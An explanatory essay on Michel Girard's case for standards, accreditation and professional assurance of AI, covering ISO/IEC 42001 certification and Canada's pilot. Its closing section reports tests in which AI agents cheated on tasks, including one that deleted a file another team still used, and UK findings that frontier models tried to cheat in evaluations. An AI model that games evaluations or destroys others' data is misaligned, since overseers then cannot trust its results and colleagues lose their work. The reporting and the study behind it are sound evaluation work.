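# Michel Girard on conformity assessment and certification for trustworthy AI

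## Girard's starting point: how standards, certification and accreditation work

Michel Girard is a Canadian specialist in technical standards and a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. He argues that broad principles for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) can be checked when committees write them into standards, independent bodies assess organizations and systems against those standards, and accreditation bodies check the assessors. Canada has long managed the safety of electrical goods, boilers and elevators this way, and Girard wants governments to do the same for digital technology.

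Girard has worked at two of the organizations that run Canada's standards system. He has a doctorate in history from the University of Ottawa and held posts at Environment Canada, Agriculture Canada and the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency. He also directed the Ottawa office of the Canadian Standards Association (CSA), which writes standards and, through its commercial arm, tests products against them. From 2009 to 2018 he was vice president for strategy at the Standards Council of Canada (SCC), the federal corporation that oversees that system. According to the Wilson Center's short biography, *Michel Girard*, he led the SCC's project to monitor standards in Canadian regulations and managed the negotiation of standards clauses in Canada's trade agreement with the European Union.

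Girard still works with bodies that have an interest in the outcome. He contributes to the Digital Governance Standards Institute, which writes Canadian standards for AI, digital identity and data. CPA Ontario, the professional body for the province's accountants, names him as "program founder" of its training in digital assurance, a line of work that his proposals would expand. Because he comes from the system he recommends, he is a good guide to its procedures. But his judgments of how well it performs are an insider's, and he gives no figures for some of the most important ones.

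### How a committee writes a standard

A standard is a document that sets requirements for a product, service, process or organization. Usually a committee of affected parties agrees on the text. *Discerning signal from noise* (2023), a white paper on AI standards that the Schwartz Reisman Institute wrote for the SCC, notes that standards start out voluntary but a law can make one mandatory. The SCC accredits organizations that draft standards but does not draft any itself. It accredited four Canadian organizations in 1970 and began adding American ones in 2012. Girard's *Enhancing Compliance with Privacy Legislation through Standardization* (2023), a CIGI paper on privacy law, lists fourteen of these organizations and describes how they work more fully than his other writing does.

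An organization that wants to write a new Canadian standard first registers the project with the SCC. It has to show that no international standard already covers the subject, that a new one would bring a net benefit, and that at least one group of stakeholders supports it. Anyone with an interest then has 15 days to object. The SCC does not allow duplicate national standards, reasoning that Canada has too few experts to maintain them.

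The organization next recruits a technical committee, normally of 16 to 32 people, with a balance of industry, regulators, academics or technical experts, and consumer representatives. Some committees are larger. The Canadian Electrical Code committee can have up to 41 members, according to Burr in *How the Canadian Electrical Code, Part I Is Amended*, and some Digital Governance Standards Institute committees, which meet online, have grown to more than 100. Often a stakeholder supplies a "seed document", which the committee works through section by section. The draft then goes out for public review, and the committee must accept or reject every comment and record the decision. In the formal ballot that follows, approval requires more than a simple majority but not unanimity, and at least one member of each stakeholder group must vote in favour. The SCC can then approve the text as a National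 Standard of Canada. The committee reconvenes to review the standard every five years, or sooner if the technology changes.

Developing a standard used to take 18 to 36 months. Canadian organizations can now finish within a year, and online committees can finish in months. When speed matters more than full consensus, an organization can instead publish a technical specification, which needs only limited peer review.

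In a talk to federal civil servants, published in the Canada School of Public Service's *The New Economy Series* (2020), Girard warned that standards bodies are not the United Nations: "they only reflect the views of those who will invest the time". Companies join partly because they hope a standard will require technology they have patented. Latecomers tend to have little influence, because whole industries retool to meet the first edition of a standard and nobody wants to start again.

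Girard concludes that regulators should be involved early. When regulators expect to use a standard in law, a few of them normally sit on the committee. A regulator's vote to publish the text does not bind any government to it. Each jurisdiction decides afterwards whether to adopt the standard as written, adopt it with changes, or not adopt it. If a regulation names the standard, compliance becomes compulsory in that jurisdiction. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, and Girard would like Parliament to take it further.

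### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

Conformity assessment is any activity that shows whether something meets stated requirements, such as a laboratory test, an inspection, an audit or certification. There are three types, which differ in who carries them out. In first-party assessment, the supplier does the assessing. For example, a manufacturer selling in the European Union can in some cases run its own tests and affix the CE mark, which declares that a product complies with EU rules. In second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the result and is typically a customer. Girard's example is a firm that asks an employee from a chartered profession for an opinion on its compliance, though by that definition this looks closer to first-party assessment. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of both supplier and customer, and Girard's argument relies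 mostly on this kind of assessor.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, a person or a management system meets a standard. For a product, the certifier tests samples. A management system is the set of policies and procedures an organization uses to set goals, handle risk and correct faults. It cannot be tested the way a product can, so auditors examine the organization. The best-known management system standards are the ISO 9000 series, which covers quality. ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI.

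A certificate is unreliable if the certifier is incompetent or beholden to its client, so accreditation formally checks for both problems. In Canada, the SCC runs ten accreditation programs with more than 600 customers. Most of the programs apply international standards from the 17000 series, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each standard in the table sets requirements for one kind of body, and the first applies to accreditation bodies such as the SCC.

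| Standard | Body that must meet it |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Bodies that certify persons |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation and verification bodies, which check claims |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services |

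Girard has high hopes for ISO/IEC 17029, which was only published in 2019, because it lets accountants, engineers and other professionals check claims about digital systems.

The last part of the system allows results to be accepted across borders. Exporters want "one standard, one test, one certification, applicable everywhere", a slogan Girard quotes. National accreditation bodies come close to this by inspecting one another. Peers from other countries visit each body, examine its staff's competence, its operations and its handling of complaints, and decide whether it meets the international requirements. If it does, the other participating bodies can accept test results and certificates from the laboratories and certifiers it has accredited, so exporters don't have to repeat the tests.

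When Girard wrote, two associations ran most of this peer review worldwide: the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certification and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for laboratories. A single organization replaced both on 1 January 2026, according to the Asia Pacific accreditation association (APAC) in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*. One recognition arrangement now covers what the two earlier ones did, according to IAF (2026). The names in Girard's papers are therefore out of date, but the mechanism he describes is intact.

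Mutual recognition lets countries accept each other's assessments even when their requirements differ. For example, once the conformity assessment protocol in the trade agreement between Canada and the European Union is fully in force, a Canadian laboratory will be able to certify Canadian goods for sale in Europe, but it will have to test them against the relevant European standards.

### An electrical product in Canada

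Girard describes product certification in general terms, but a toaster can serve as an example. Its manufacturer signs a contract with a certification body that the SCC has accredited. The body tests prototypes, and later samples from production, against the standard for that type of appliance; the CSA alone manages more than 700 electrical standards and related tools. If the samples pass, the toaster carries the body's certification mark and a number that identifies the standard used in the test. Anyone can look up the mark, because certification bodies publish lists of their marks and the corresponding standards.

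Public authorities become involved once products are on sale. Each province has chief inspectors for fields such as electricity, gas and elevators, most of whom report directly to a minister. Their field inspectors visit stores and remove goods without a proper mark from the shelves. Regulators play no part in certifying the toaster, and they retest it only if consumers report systematic defects.

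The Canadian Electrical Code, which the CSA has published since 1927, creates a second barrier, when equipment is installed. It is a safety code, a set of rules for a whole sector that a committee drafts for governments to adopt as law, and it covers the installation and maintenance of electrical equipment. Under Part I of the Code, people may legally install only approved products (Standards Council of Canada, 2024). Most provinces and territories adopt a particular edition, sometimes with local amendments; Ontario's version is the Ontario Electrical Safety Code. The chief inspectors also meet privately, through an advisory council that the CSA created, to discuss defective and counterfeit products and decide which new standards they need.

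This arrangement saves the state money, because it needs inspectors who can recognize a mark but not laboratories to test every product. It also makes the manufacturer the certification body's client. Until Canada's free trade agreement with the United States in the 1980s, only the CSA and Underwriters Laboratories of Canada certified consumer products in Canada. Many more bodies now compete for the work, and some organizations that write standards, including the CSA, earn money from certification and can put part of the profit back into standards. The SCC's checks on impartiality are therefore quite important.

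Girard writes that the system "proved to be effective" and that few product defects lead to accidents, injuries or deaths. He gives no rate and no comparison with a country that relies on suppliers' own declarations, so the claim rests largely on his experience and on the support of inspectors, who he says overwhelmingly favour third-party certification. He also mentions that senior safety officials have begun to discuss uncertified goods that Canadians buy online, which inspectors will not find by visiting stores.

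In 2020, according to the SCC data that Girard cites, Canadian regulations contained 6,073 references to standards and safety codes, 1,535 of them in federal rules and 4,538 in provincial and territorial ones. These are counts of references, so a standard that several provinces cite is presumably counted several times. Girard blurred this distinction before a House of Commons committee in 2024, when he spoke of "more than 6,000 standards", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. But one reference to a safety code can bring in every standard listed in its annexes, and in the same testimony he put the total, codes included, at more than 10,000. In 2018, only 38 percent of the references in federal regulations were to Canadian standards.

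### The step from toasters to digital systems

Girard infers from this record that a method which keeps tangible products safe can do the same for software, data and AI. He told the civil servants in 2020 that standards matter as much in the intangible economy as in the tangible one, and suggested, for example, a single safety code for 5G networks covering health, interoperability and cybersecurity. He told the parliamentary committee that "we're seeing the same thing" in digital technologies, and pointed to the thousands of Canadians who already help write standards for AI, electronic wallets and face recognition. Extending the method to AI requires little change in legal drafting. Girard's sample clause showing how a regulation might cite a standard simply requires an AI system to conform with CAN/CIOSC 101, a Canadian standard on the ethical design and use of automated decision systems.

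Girard cites one long-running precedent outside physical goods, the model code for the protection of personal information that the CSA published in 1996. The code was built on ten principles and took years of work by a committee that included staff from the Ontario and federal privacy commissioners' offices. A CSA subsidiary offered companies three levels of recognition: a declaration of intent to apply the code, verification that they had implemented it to an acceptable standard, and registration. Federal privacy legislation later reproduced the code in a schedule, and Girard calls this a success story. But the law adopted only the principles and did not mention the workbook and guidance that the CSA had written to help companies apply them. Girard concedes that few privacy compliance programs have succeeded in Canada since. He thinks this is because companies and professional bodies will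 not invest in such programs unless regulators commit themselves from the start.

The inference from toasters to AI also depends on some assumptions built into product certification. One is that the certified product stays the same. The certification body tests a handful of samples, and its mark then covers every unit that leaves the factory. This is reasonable as long as the units match the samples and keep behaving as the samples did in the laboratory. For a digital system, the version in use would have to remain close enough to the version the assessor examined.

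The requirements must also be measurable, so that two competent laboratories testing the same toaster would reach the same verdict. Girard recognizes that some of what people want from AI cannot be measured this way. In *A Two-Track Approach for Trustworthy AI* (2022), he reserves product certification for AI that is built into physical goods and can be judged by objective criteria, and proposes professional assurance for "subjective criteria, values and ethics".

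Finally, failures have to be visible. Regulators can leave certified toasters alone until complaints arrive because the owner of a toaster that catches fire knows what happened and which product caused it. To supervise digital systems in the same way, regulators would have to rely on people harmed by an error to notice it, trace it to the system and report it.

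## Two routes for checking AI: product certification and professional assurance

Girard proposes to address the measurement problem by having different assessors check different kinds of AI. His 2022 policy brief on the two tracks begins with two kinds of harm. An algorithm inside a machine can make the machine fail and injure someone. An algorithm that makes decisions about people can reproduce the prejudices in flawed data and harm a minority without malfunctioning.

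Girard would leave AI in tangible products to the certification bodies that already test electrical goods. In 2022 he saw the European Union and the United Kingdom moving toward the same approach, since both wanted to add AI requirements to many existing standards and safety codes. A company that makes elevators with an AI controller would then go to its usual certifier and undergo more tests.

Girard proposes adapting "assurance as a service", a practice from accounting, to AI that deals with people in the delivery of services, where values and ethics are involved. An independent professional examines a claim and reports a conclusion to the people who rely on it. In the same brief, Girard reviews proposals for a new chartered profession that would do this work for AI. His 2023 paper on privacy relies instead on existing professions.

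The boundary between the routes is blurry. A handheld scanner that uses AI to detect skin cancer is a tangible product, and a laboratory can measure how many cancers it misses. But someone must still decide how many more it may miss on dark skin than on light skin, which is a question of fairness. A bank's chatbot delivers a service, yet a tester can count how often it states the wrong balance. Choosing a route for each claim about a product or service would be more workable, and one product might then need both. Girard's wording is compatible with this, since he ties each route to a type of criterion as well as to a type of AI.

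### What ISO/IEC 17029 changed

Girard expects assessors for the second route to come through ISO/IEC 17029, the 2019 standard for bodies that check claims. Such a body can verify a claim about the past by confirming that the client has stated it truthfully, or validate a claim about the future by confirming that it is plausible for its intended use. Girard calls the standard's release a "watershed moment" because it "formally opened the door" to accountants and other professionals.

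The standard also lets an industry body or trade association become a "program owner". The owner writes and maintains the rules for checking claims in its field. These rules set out what the check covers, how competent the assessors must be, which steps they follow, what evidence they gather and how they report. An association of recruitment software companies could run such a program for its members.

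AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), already works in a similar way. The audit firm Schellman (2026) announced that it had become the standard's first authorized auditor. The announcement's headline uses the word "accredited", but permission to audit against one private standard is different from assessment by a national accreditation body. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes the program as being at its starting point and argues that the certificate's worth will depend on its structure, governance and market acceptance.

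When ISO/IEC 17029 was published in 2019, Canadian accountants already had a standard for checking claims about things other than past financial results, the Canadian Standard on Assurance Engagements (CSAE) 3000. "Watershed" is therefore probably too strong a word for the 2019 publication. CSAE 3000 derives from a 2013 international standard and applies to reports dated from 30 June 2017, according to IAS Plus' *CSAE 3000, Attestation Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews*. ISO/IEC 17029 adds a way for an accreditation body to check the firm that does the work, which opens the prospect of recognition abroad. Accreditation bodies have to set up programs before firms can use the standard. Of the ten SCC accreditation programs that Girard listed in 2023, only one was for validation and verification, and it covered greenhouse gas claims.

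Girard also trains accountants for this work as one of three instructors on CPA Ontario's *Certificate in Mastering Digital Assurance in the Age of AI*, an on-demand course that counts for 30 hours of professional development and two hours of ethics. It teaches how to negotiate and conduct an engagement under the CSAE 3000 series, and it introduces AI as one of several fields that have standards. Students go through five standards clause by clause. These cover data stewardship, digital identity, digital governance, cyber resiliency in health care and basic security for small firms, but none is specifically about AI.

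### The five elements, applied to a hiring tool

Girard divides an assurance engagement into five elements: a relationship between three parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a conclusion. He takes the list from a 2021 roadmap by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body.

In a hypothetical case, a software company sells a tool that reads résumés and decides which applicants to invite to an interview. The company advertises the tool as fair and hires an accounting firm to check that claim.

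The software company is the responsible party, the accounting firm is the practitioner, and the employers who might buy the tool are the users of the report. Job applicants have the most to lose from an unfair tool, but they are not among the three parties unless someone names them as users. They might never see the report. The sample report in CPA Canada's *FAQ for auditors* (2020), a guide from the national accountants' body, includes an optional clause restricting who may receive the report.

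The subject matter is what the tool did over an agreed period, such as six months. "Fair selection" is too vague to examine, so the company turns it into a written statement about selection rates, meaning the share of applicants from each group whom the tool invited. Because the company measures the rates and the firm checks the statement, this is an attestation engagement, which CSAE 3000 governs. If the firm measured the rates itself, this would be a direct engagement under a companion standard, CSAE 3001.

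Next come the criteria, which the CPA Ontario course teaches must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The company proposes a single test: the selection rate for group B must be at least 0.80 of the rate for group A. American enforcement agencies adopted the same fraction in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring. The tool's results look like this:

| | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
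|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | |
| Invited | 180 | 100 | |
| Selection rate | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 130 | |
| Qualified applicants invited | 160 | 78 | |
| Selection rate among the qualified | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |

The tool passes the company's test with a ratio of 0.83. The firm must then gather evidence that the figures are right. It could recalculate the rates from the tool's logs, look for missing applications and find out how the company determined each applicant's group. A small error could change the result. If the tool had really invited 95 people from group B, the ratio would be 0.79 and the tool would fail. The firm also needs access to the logs, but Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* reports that AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software.

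The form of the conclusion depends on how much assurance the company has paid for. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the firm gives a positive opinion that the statement follows the criteria in all material respects, meaning that it contains no error likely to influence its users' decisions. The *FAQ for auditors* describes this as a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. In a limited assurance engagement, the firm does less work and reports only whether it noticed anything that suggests the statement is materially wrong. It must say in its report that this level of assurance is substantially lower. In a limited assurance engagement for the hiring tool, the firm might interview staff and check the company's arithmetic but not search the logs.

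Both levels describe how confident the firm is that the ratio is correct, not whether 0.80 is fair or whether this ratio is the right one to use. The lower half of the table covers only the applicants from the upper half whom human recruiters consider qualified. The tool invited 80 percent of the qualified applicants in group A and 60 percent of those in group B, a ratio of 0.75, so it would fail under the same threshold. An accountant can calculate both ratios exactly, but choosing between them requires deciding whether fairness means similar rates for all applicants or similar rates for qualified ones. Someone must also decide which groups to compare and whether to trust the recruiters' opinion of who is qualified, since the recruiters may be biased too.

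The figures are also weak evidence of how the tool will perform in the future. Treating the 1,000 applicants as a random sample gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.68 to 1.03 for the company's ratio. The firm can verify that the ratio was 0.83 over those six months, but it could not validate a claim that the ratio will stay above 0.80 from these figures alone. An honest report would therefore replace "selects fairly" with a statement of the ratio for those six months, which is useful to an employer but much less than the company advertised.

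### Who chooses the criteria

The accounting profession has identified the same gap. In a 2025 joint paper on AI assurance, CPA Canada and its American counterpart, the AICPA, named the lack of suitable criteria as one of the main obstacles, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. Without agreed criteria for qualities such as fairness and explainability, readers can interpret any conclusion differently.

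Under the joint paper's workaround, the responsible party, or whoever commissions the engagement, may select the criteria, provided that the commissioning party judges them appropriate for its purposes. This creates another problem, because the maker of the hiring tool could choose the ratio it passes and leave out the one it fails. The practitioner would have grounds to object, since criteria must be neutral and complete, but would be objecting to a paying client. In an interview with the Journal of Accountancy, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware called the discussion before an examination "scope negotiation".

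Girard replies that standards committees should supply the criteria. Canadian assurance rules support this, since they recognize "established criteria" from an authorized body of experts that follows a transparent process. A National Standard of Canada would seem to qualify. A company that had to use a committee's test could not choose an easier one.

This works only if the committee is willing to write a test that someone can fail. In a 2025 thesis on AI standards, Gornet finds that standards organizations avoid hard choices about values by keeping their texts general. The resulting standards repeat the ethics charters they were supposed to make precise. For the hiring tool, a standard that only tells companies to "consider fairness across groups" would give the accountant no more to check against than the company's advertisement did.

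A Government of Canada (2025) document on accessibility has clauses on equitable performance across user groups and on disaggregated metrics, which are results that a company reports separately for each group. These metrics give an assessor numbers to check, but someone still has to set the passing score.

A committee that does set one is making a political decision, so its membership matters. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *The Missing Pillar*, a critique of Canada's AI strategy, warns against certification criteria that technical insiders write in private. It reports that only 38 percent of the major AI ethics guidance documents mentioned any stakeholder engagement. Girard has a good answer to this concern, because Canadian rules require balanced committees and public review. Those rules give consumer representatives a place on the committee, but not the time or technical staff of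 a large company.

### Who pays the assessor

In professional assurance, the company that wants a favourable report usually selects and pays the practitioner. Product certification has the same weakness, but if a laboratory passes a defective toaster, another laboratory could repeat the test and expose the mistake. An opinion based on professional judgment is harder to prove wrong.

The people the Journal of Accountancy interviewed about AI expect AI assurance to resemble SOC reports, which cover how service companies control their data and systems. Competition can weaken the credibility of these reports. The journal's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* describes practitioners who sign reports within days or weeks, and warns that those who accept unrealistic deadlines along with a referral may put their independence in question. A client who needs the report only to close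 a sale has little reason to pay for a slower one.

Girard would rely on accreditation and on professions that can discipline their members. Financial auditing already has such oversight, but it is imperfect. As of September 2025, the Canadian Public Accountability Board, which inspects auditors, had found significant problems in nine of the 59 files it examined at the country's four largest audit firms and in four of ten at other firms, according to its *2025 interim inspections results* (2025). The samples are small, but financial audits have detailed rules and decades of practice behind them, and AI assurance has neither. The conflict of interest would shrink if a regulator or an industry program, rather than the company, chose the assessor. ISO/IEC 17029's program owners could write such a rule, at least if they were independent of the companies they cover.

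### Weak demand, and what the United Kingdom decided

Companies won't volunteer for an assessment they expect to fail, and they gain little from passing one if their customers don't ask for proof. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that third-party assurers made up a relatively small part of a British AI assurance market worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. It also found weak market incentives to invest in new assurance methods.

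The government thinks the AI assurance market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the adoption of AI come down. That would be more than eighteenfold growth, but in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, an executive of the trade association techUK speaks of sixfold growth over the next decade. The estimates are too far apart for either to be much of a guide. There are some signs that demand is growing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that investors want assurance evidence before they invest, that insurers consider it in coverage decisions and that buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. However, techUK's members would benefit from such a market, and techUK doesn't say how many buyers do this.

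Girard does not expect voluntary demand to be enough. Given the disappointing record of Canadian privacy programs, he wants regulators to help design the new programs and then adopt the standards they are based on.

The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance: certifying or registering the people who do it, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It left certification of AI products out of scope. It chose to begin with the people, but concluded that setting up a regulated professional body immediately "may be premature". It judged the market too immature for the other two options to deliver their full benefits, partly because there are few standards for an accreditation body to apply. It also worried that certifying assurance processes now would suggest a consensus that experts have not reached.

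A consortium led by BCS, the British professional body for computing, is now preparing a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a survey of the information assurers need from their clients. BCS says the consortium will run for an initial year. Its members include the national accreditation body and the British Standards Institution. They have not yet decided whether the eventual profession should use certification or registration, which BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists as a question to explore.

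The British decision supports Girard's view that AI needs recognized professional assessors, but the UK government wants to define the skills first, while he starts with an accreditation standard and existing professions. His best reply would be that chartered accountants already have licences, codes of conduct and a standard for assurance engagements, so Canada can begin without waiting for a new profession.

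That would give AI assurance a disciplined procedure, but accountants would still have to learn or hire much of the expertise. Research for the UK government with the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors must be able to assess a system's wider effects on society, and that technical roles require deep knowledge of complex AI. Accounting Today reports that CPA Canada and the AICPA also expect some teams to need data scientists or AI engineers. In the hiring case, an accountant could confirm the ratio of 0.83, but might need a specialist to discover that the tool was penalizing employment gaps, which are more common in group B.

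## What certification to ISO/IEC 42001 shows

Girard has written less about certifying organizations than about certifying products. In his 2023 paper on privacy law, he says that certified professionals audit an organization's management system, "often through large auditing firms". His examples are the ISO 9000 series on quality and the ISO 31000 series on risk management. ISO 31000 is a poor example because it gives guidance rather than requirements, and ISO does not intend it for certification. His 2022 brief and 2023 papers predate ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which was published in December 2023. He does not seem to have discussed the standard by name since, but it can be used to test his argument.

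It is a good test because the whole chain he recommends, from standard to accreditation, now exists for AI management systems.

### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organizations that develop, provide or use AI. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same template as ISO's standards for quality and information security. The organization decides what its management system will cover (clause 4), and its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (clause 5). It plans how to deal with risks (clause 6), provides staff and resources (clause 7) and carries out the plans (clause 8). It then audits itself (clause 9) and corrects the faults it finds (clause 10).

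Clause 6 contains most of what is specific to AI. The organization must assess the risks to its own goals for AI and how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society. The maker of the hypothetical hiring tool would include the cost of a lawsuit in its risk assessment and the effects on qualified applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects in its impact assessment. The company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

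An annex to the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The controls cover subjects such as data, the life cycle of an AI system and relations with suppliers. An organization compares the list with the risks it has identified and writes a statement of applicability, which justifies each control it includes or leaves out. A firm that only uses AI it bought from others might leave out controls on development. Auditors can reject a weak justification, but two certified companies may still use quite different controls. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page about the company's own certificate, notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

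### One certification from start to finish

Suppose the maker of the hiring tool wants a certificate. It first proposes a scope, such as the development and operation of the tool at its Toronto office. If the company also sells a chatbot, the auditors will not look at it because it falls outside that scope. Before they arrive, the company must complete an internal audit and a management review.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, including the statement of applicability, and judge whether the scope makes sense and the company is ready. In stage 2, they normally visit the office. They interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the written procedures. For example, they might choose three recent versions of the tool and ask for the impact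 assessment of each.

If the company had released one version without an impact assessment, the auditors would record a nonconformity. They would probably call it minor, in which case the certifier could accept a plan to correct it. If the company had never done an impact assessment, the nonconformity would be major, and the company would have to correct it before getting a certificate. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision.

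The certificate typically lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit of only part of the system, and conducts a fuller audit before renewal. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate before it expires. For example, a quality-management certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2026) issued to Google expires on 10 June 2027, three years after the previous cycle ended. It applies only to the assets, services and locations described at the back.

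For the first year and a half, certifiers had no finished standard for applying this process to AI, until ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. It adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 that help certifiers demonstrate "competence, consistency and reliability" in AI audits, according to the abstract in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. These cover matters such as what auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. Knowledge of AI matters because an auditor who knew only information security could confirm that the hiring tool had an impact assessment without noticing that the assessment compared the wrong groups of applicants.

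### What Canada learned from its pilot

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) tried out AI certification before either standard was final. Its *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) describes two assessments of ATB Financial, a financial institution in Alberta, one of the organization and one of a single AI system.

The accounting firm EY assessed ATB against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, following ISO/IEC 17021-1. ATB first completed the federal government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores the risks of an AI system and the measures taken to reduce them. EY then translated the draft standard into specific controls and compared them with what ATB was doing. After making improvements and going through the assessment, ATB completed the questionnaire again and received a higher score for reducing risk.

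The SCC sees "a potential link" between certification and better management of AI risks, and the pilot cannot support much more than that. It had one participant and no comparison group, and the published report does not give the scores. ATB answered the questionnaire itself both times. Because the questionnaire gives credit for the sort of governance measures the standard calls for, a higher score does not show that any AI system worked better. EY also helped ATB meet the requirements that EY was assessing, although according to the report a certifier would normally have to do only the assessment.

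ATB and EY had the most trouble establishing whether ATB's list of its AI models was complete. Some AI comes inside ordinary business software, and some is built by teams that nobody thinks of as AI developers. An incomplete list is a serious problem for an audit that relies on samples, because auditors cannot sample a system that is missing from it. ATB also found that vendors might not agree to the controls in the standard. EY was unsure how to judge an organization that manages older kinds of AI well but is less mature with generative AI. Participants disagreed about the meaning of basic words such as "organization" and "bias", but the final text did not include their comments.

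For the second assessment, ATB chose a recommender system that directly affects its customers. The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, assessed it using its own draft certification scheme of about 100 questions, and the company Fairly AI did the testing. Unlike EY, the institute could not coach ATB. The institute removed or changed about five questions as a result of the trial. Some requirements did not apply to such a low-risk system, so the institute adjusted the scores the system had to reach. Participants also needed clearer guidance on what an AI certificate should cover, given that the system may change after the assessment.

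Only the assessment of the organization led to an accreditation program. MacCoon's *Piloting conformity assessment for responsible AI* gave March 2025 as the program's planned launch date. The SCC has since accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, MHM Advisory, according to Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*. It based the accreditation on a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 and then began moving the firm to the published version.

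Sartoretto says that the system-level part of the pilot followed ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, but the SCC's next steps did not include a program for AI systems. Canada has so far made more progress on certifying management systems, the part of AI certification that provides the least information about products. Sartoretto describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "intentionally general" and recommends that organizations in riskier fields combine it with sector schemes that have testable criteria and sampling rules, as the food industry does. This combination comes close to the product certification that Girard proposed in 2022.

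### Who has a certificate, and for what

Several of the largest AI companies have certificates. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced one in November 2024 for four named services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* reports that the audit, a year later, produced no findings. Microsoft 365 Copilot received a certificate in March 2025, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the following year's audit also found no nonconformities. A clean audit can mean that the management system is excellent or that the auditors were not thorough. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because certifiers do not publish their audit reports.

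Certificates vary widely in scope. Google's covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a management system that covers the company's "consumer and business AI products and models". Anthropic (2025) named its certifier, Schellman, and the American body that had accredited Schellman, but did not state the certificate's scope. Anthropic's support site lists the certificate in an article about its commercial products. A buyer therefore has to read the certificate itself to find out whether it covers a particular product.

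### A managed process and a model's behaviour

An accredited certificate is evidence only that, when the auditors looked, the organization had a working system for managing AI risks within the stated scope. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a certificate does not show that any particular AI system is safe, lawful or fair, and that the certifiers' own standard says the same. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum ratio for the hiring tool's selection rates. The company could record the gap between qualified applicants in the two groups, judge it acceptable under its own criteria, have a manager approve the decision and still get a certificate, as long as the decision did not contradict its AI policy or the legal duties it had identified.

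Public tests of AI models make the difference easier to see. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using. The table compares three developers' published scopes with results from the test. The Gemini 3.8 Flash figure comes from Faisal, and the Claude Fable 5.2 figure comes from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

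| Developer | Published scope | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| Anthropic | Not stated in its announcement | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |

All three developers have a certificate, yet the rates range from under 1 percent to over 60 percent. The rates for Google's models alone differ almost eightfold. This doesn't prove that Google's certificate is wrong, because its scope lists products rather than models, and Gray Swan did not test the Gemini app or examine how Google manages risk. OpenAI's low rate also isn't evidence that certification made its model more honest. A customer who wants to know whether an agent will delete other people's files would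 learn more from the test than from the certificate.

Test results also have limits, since they depend on the scenarios. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, and they came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that did best on Gray Swan's test.

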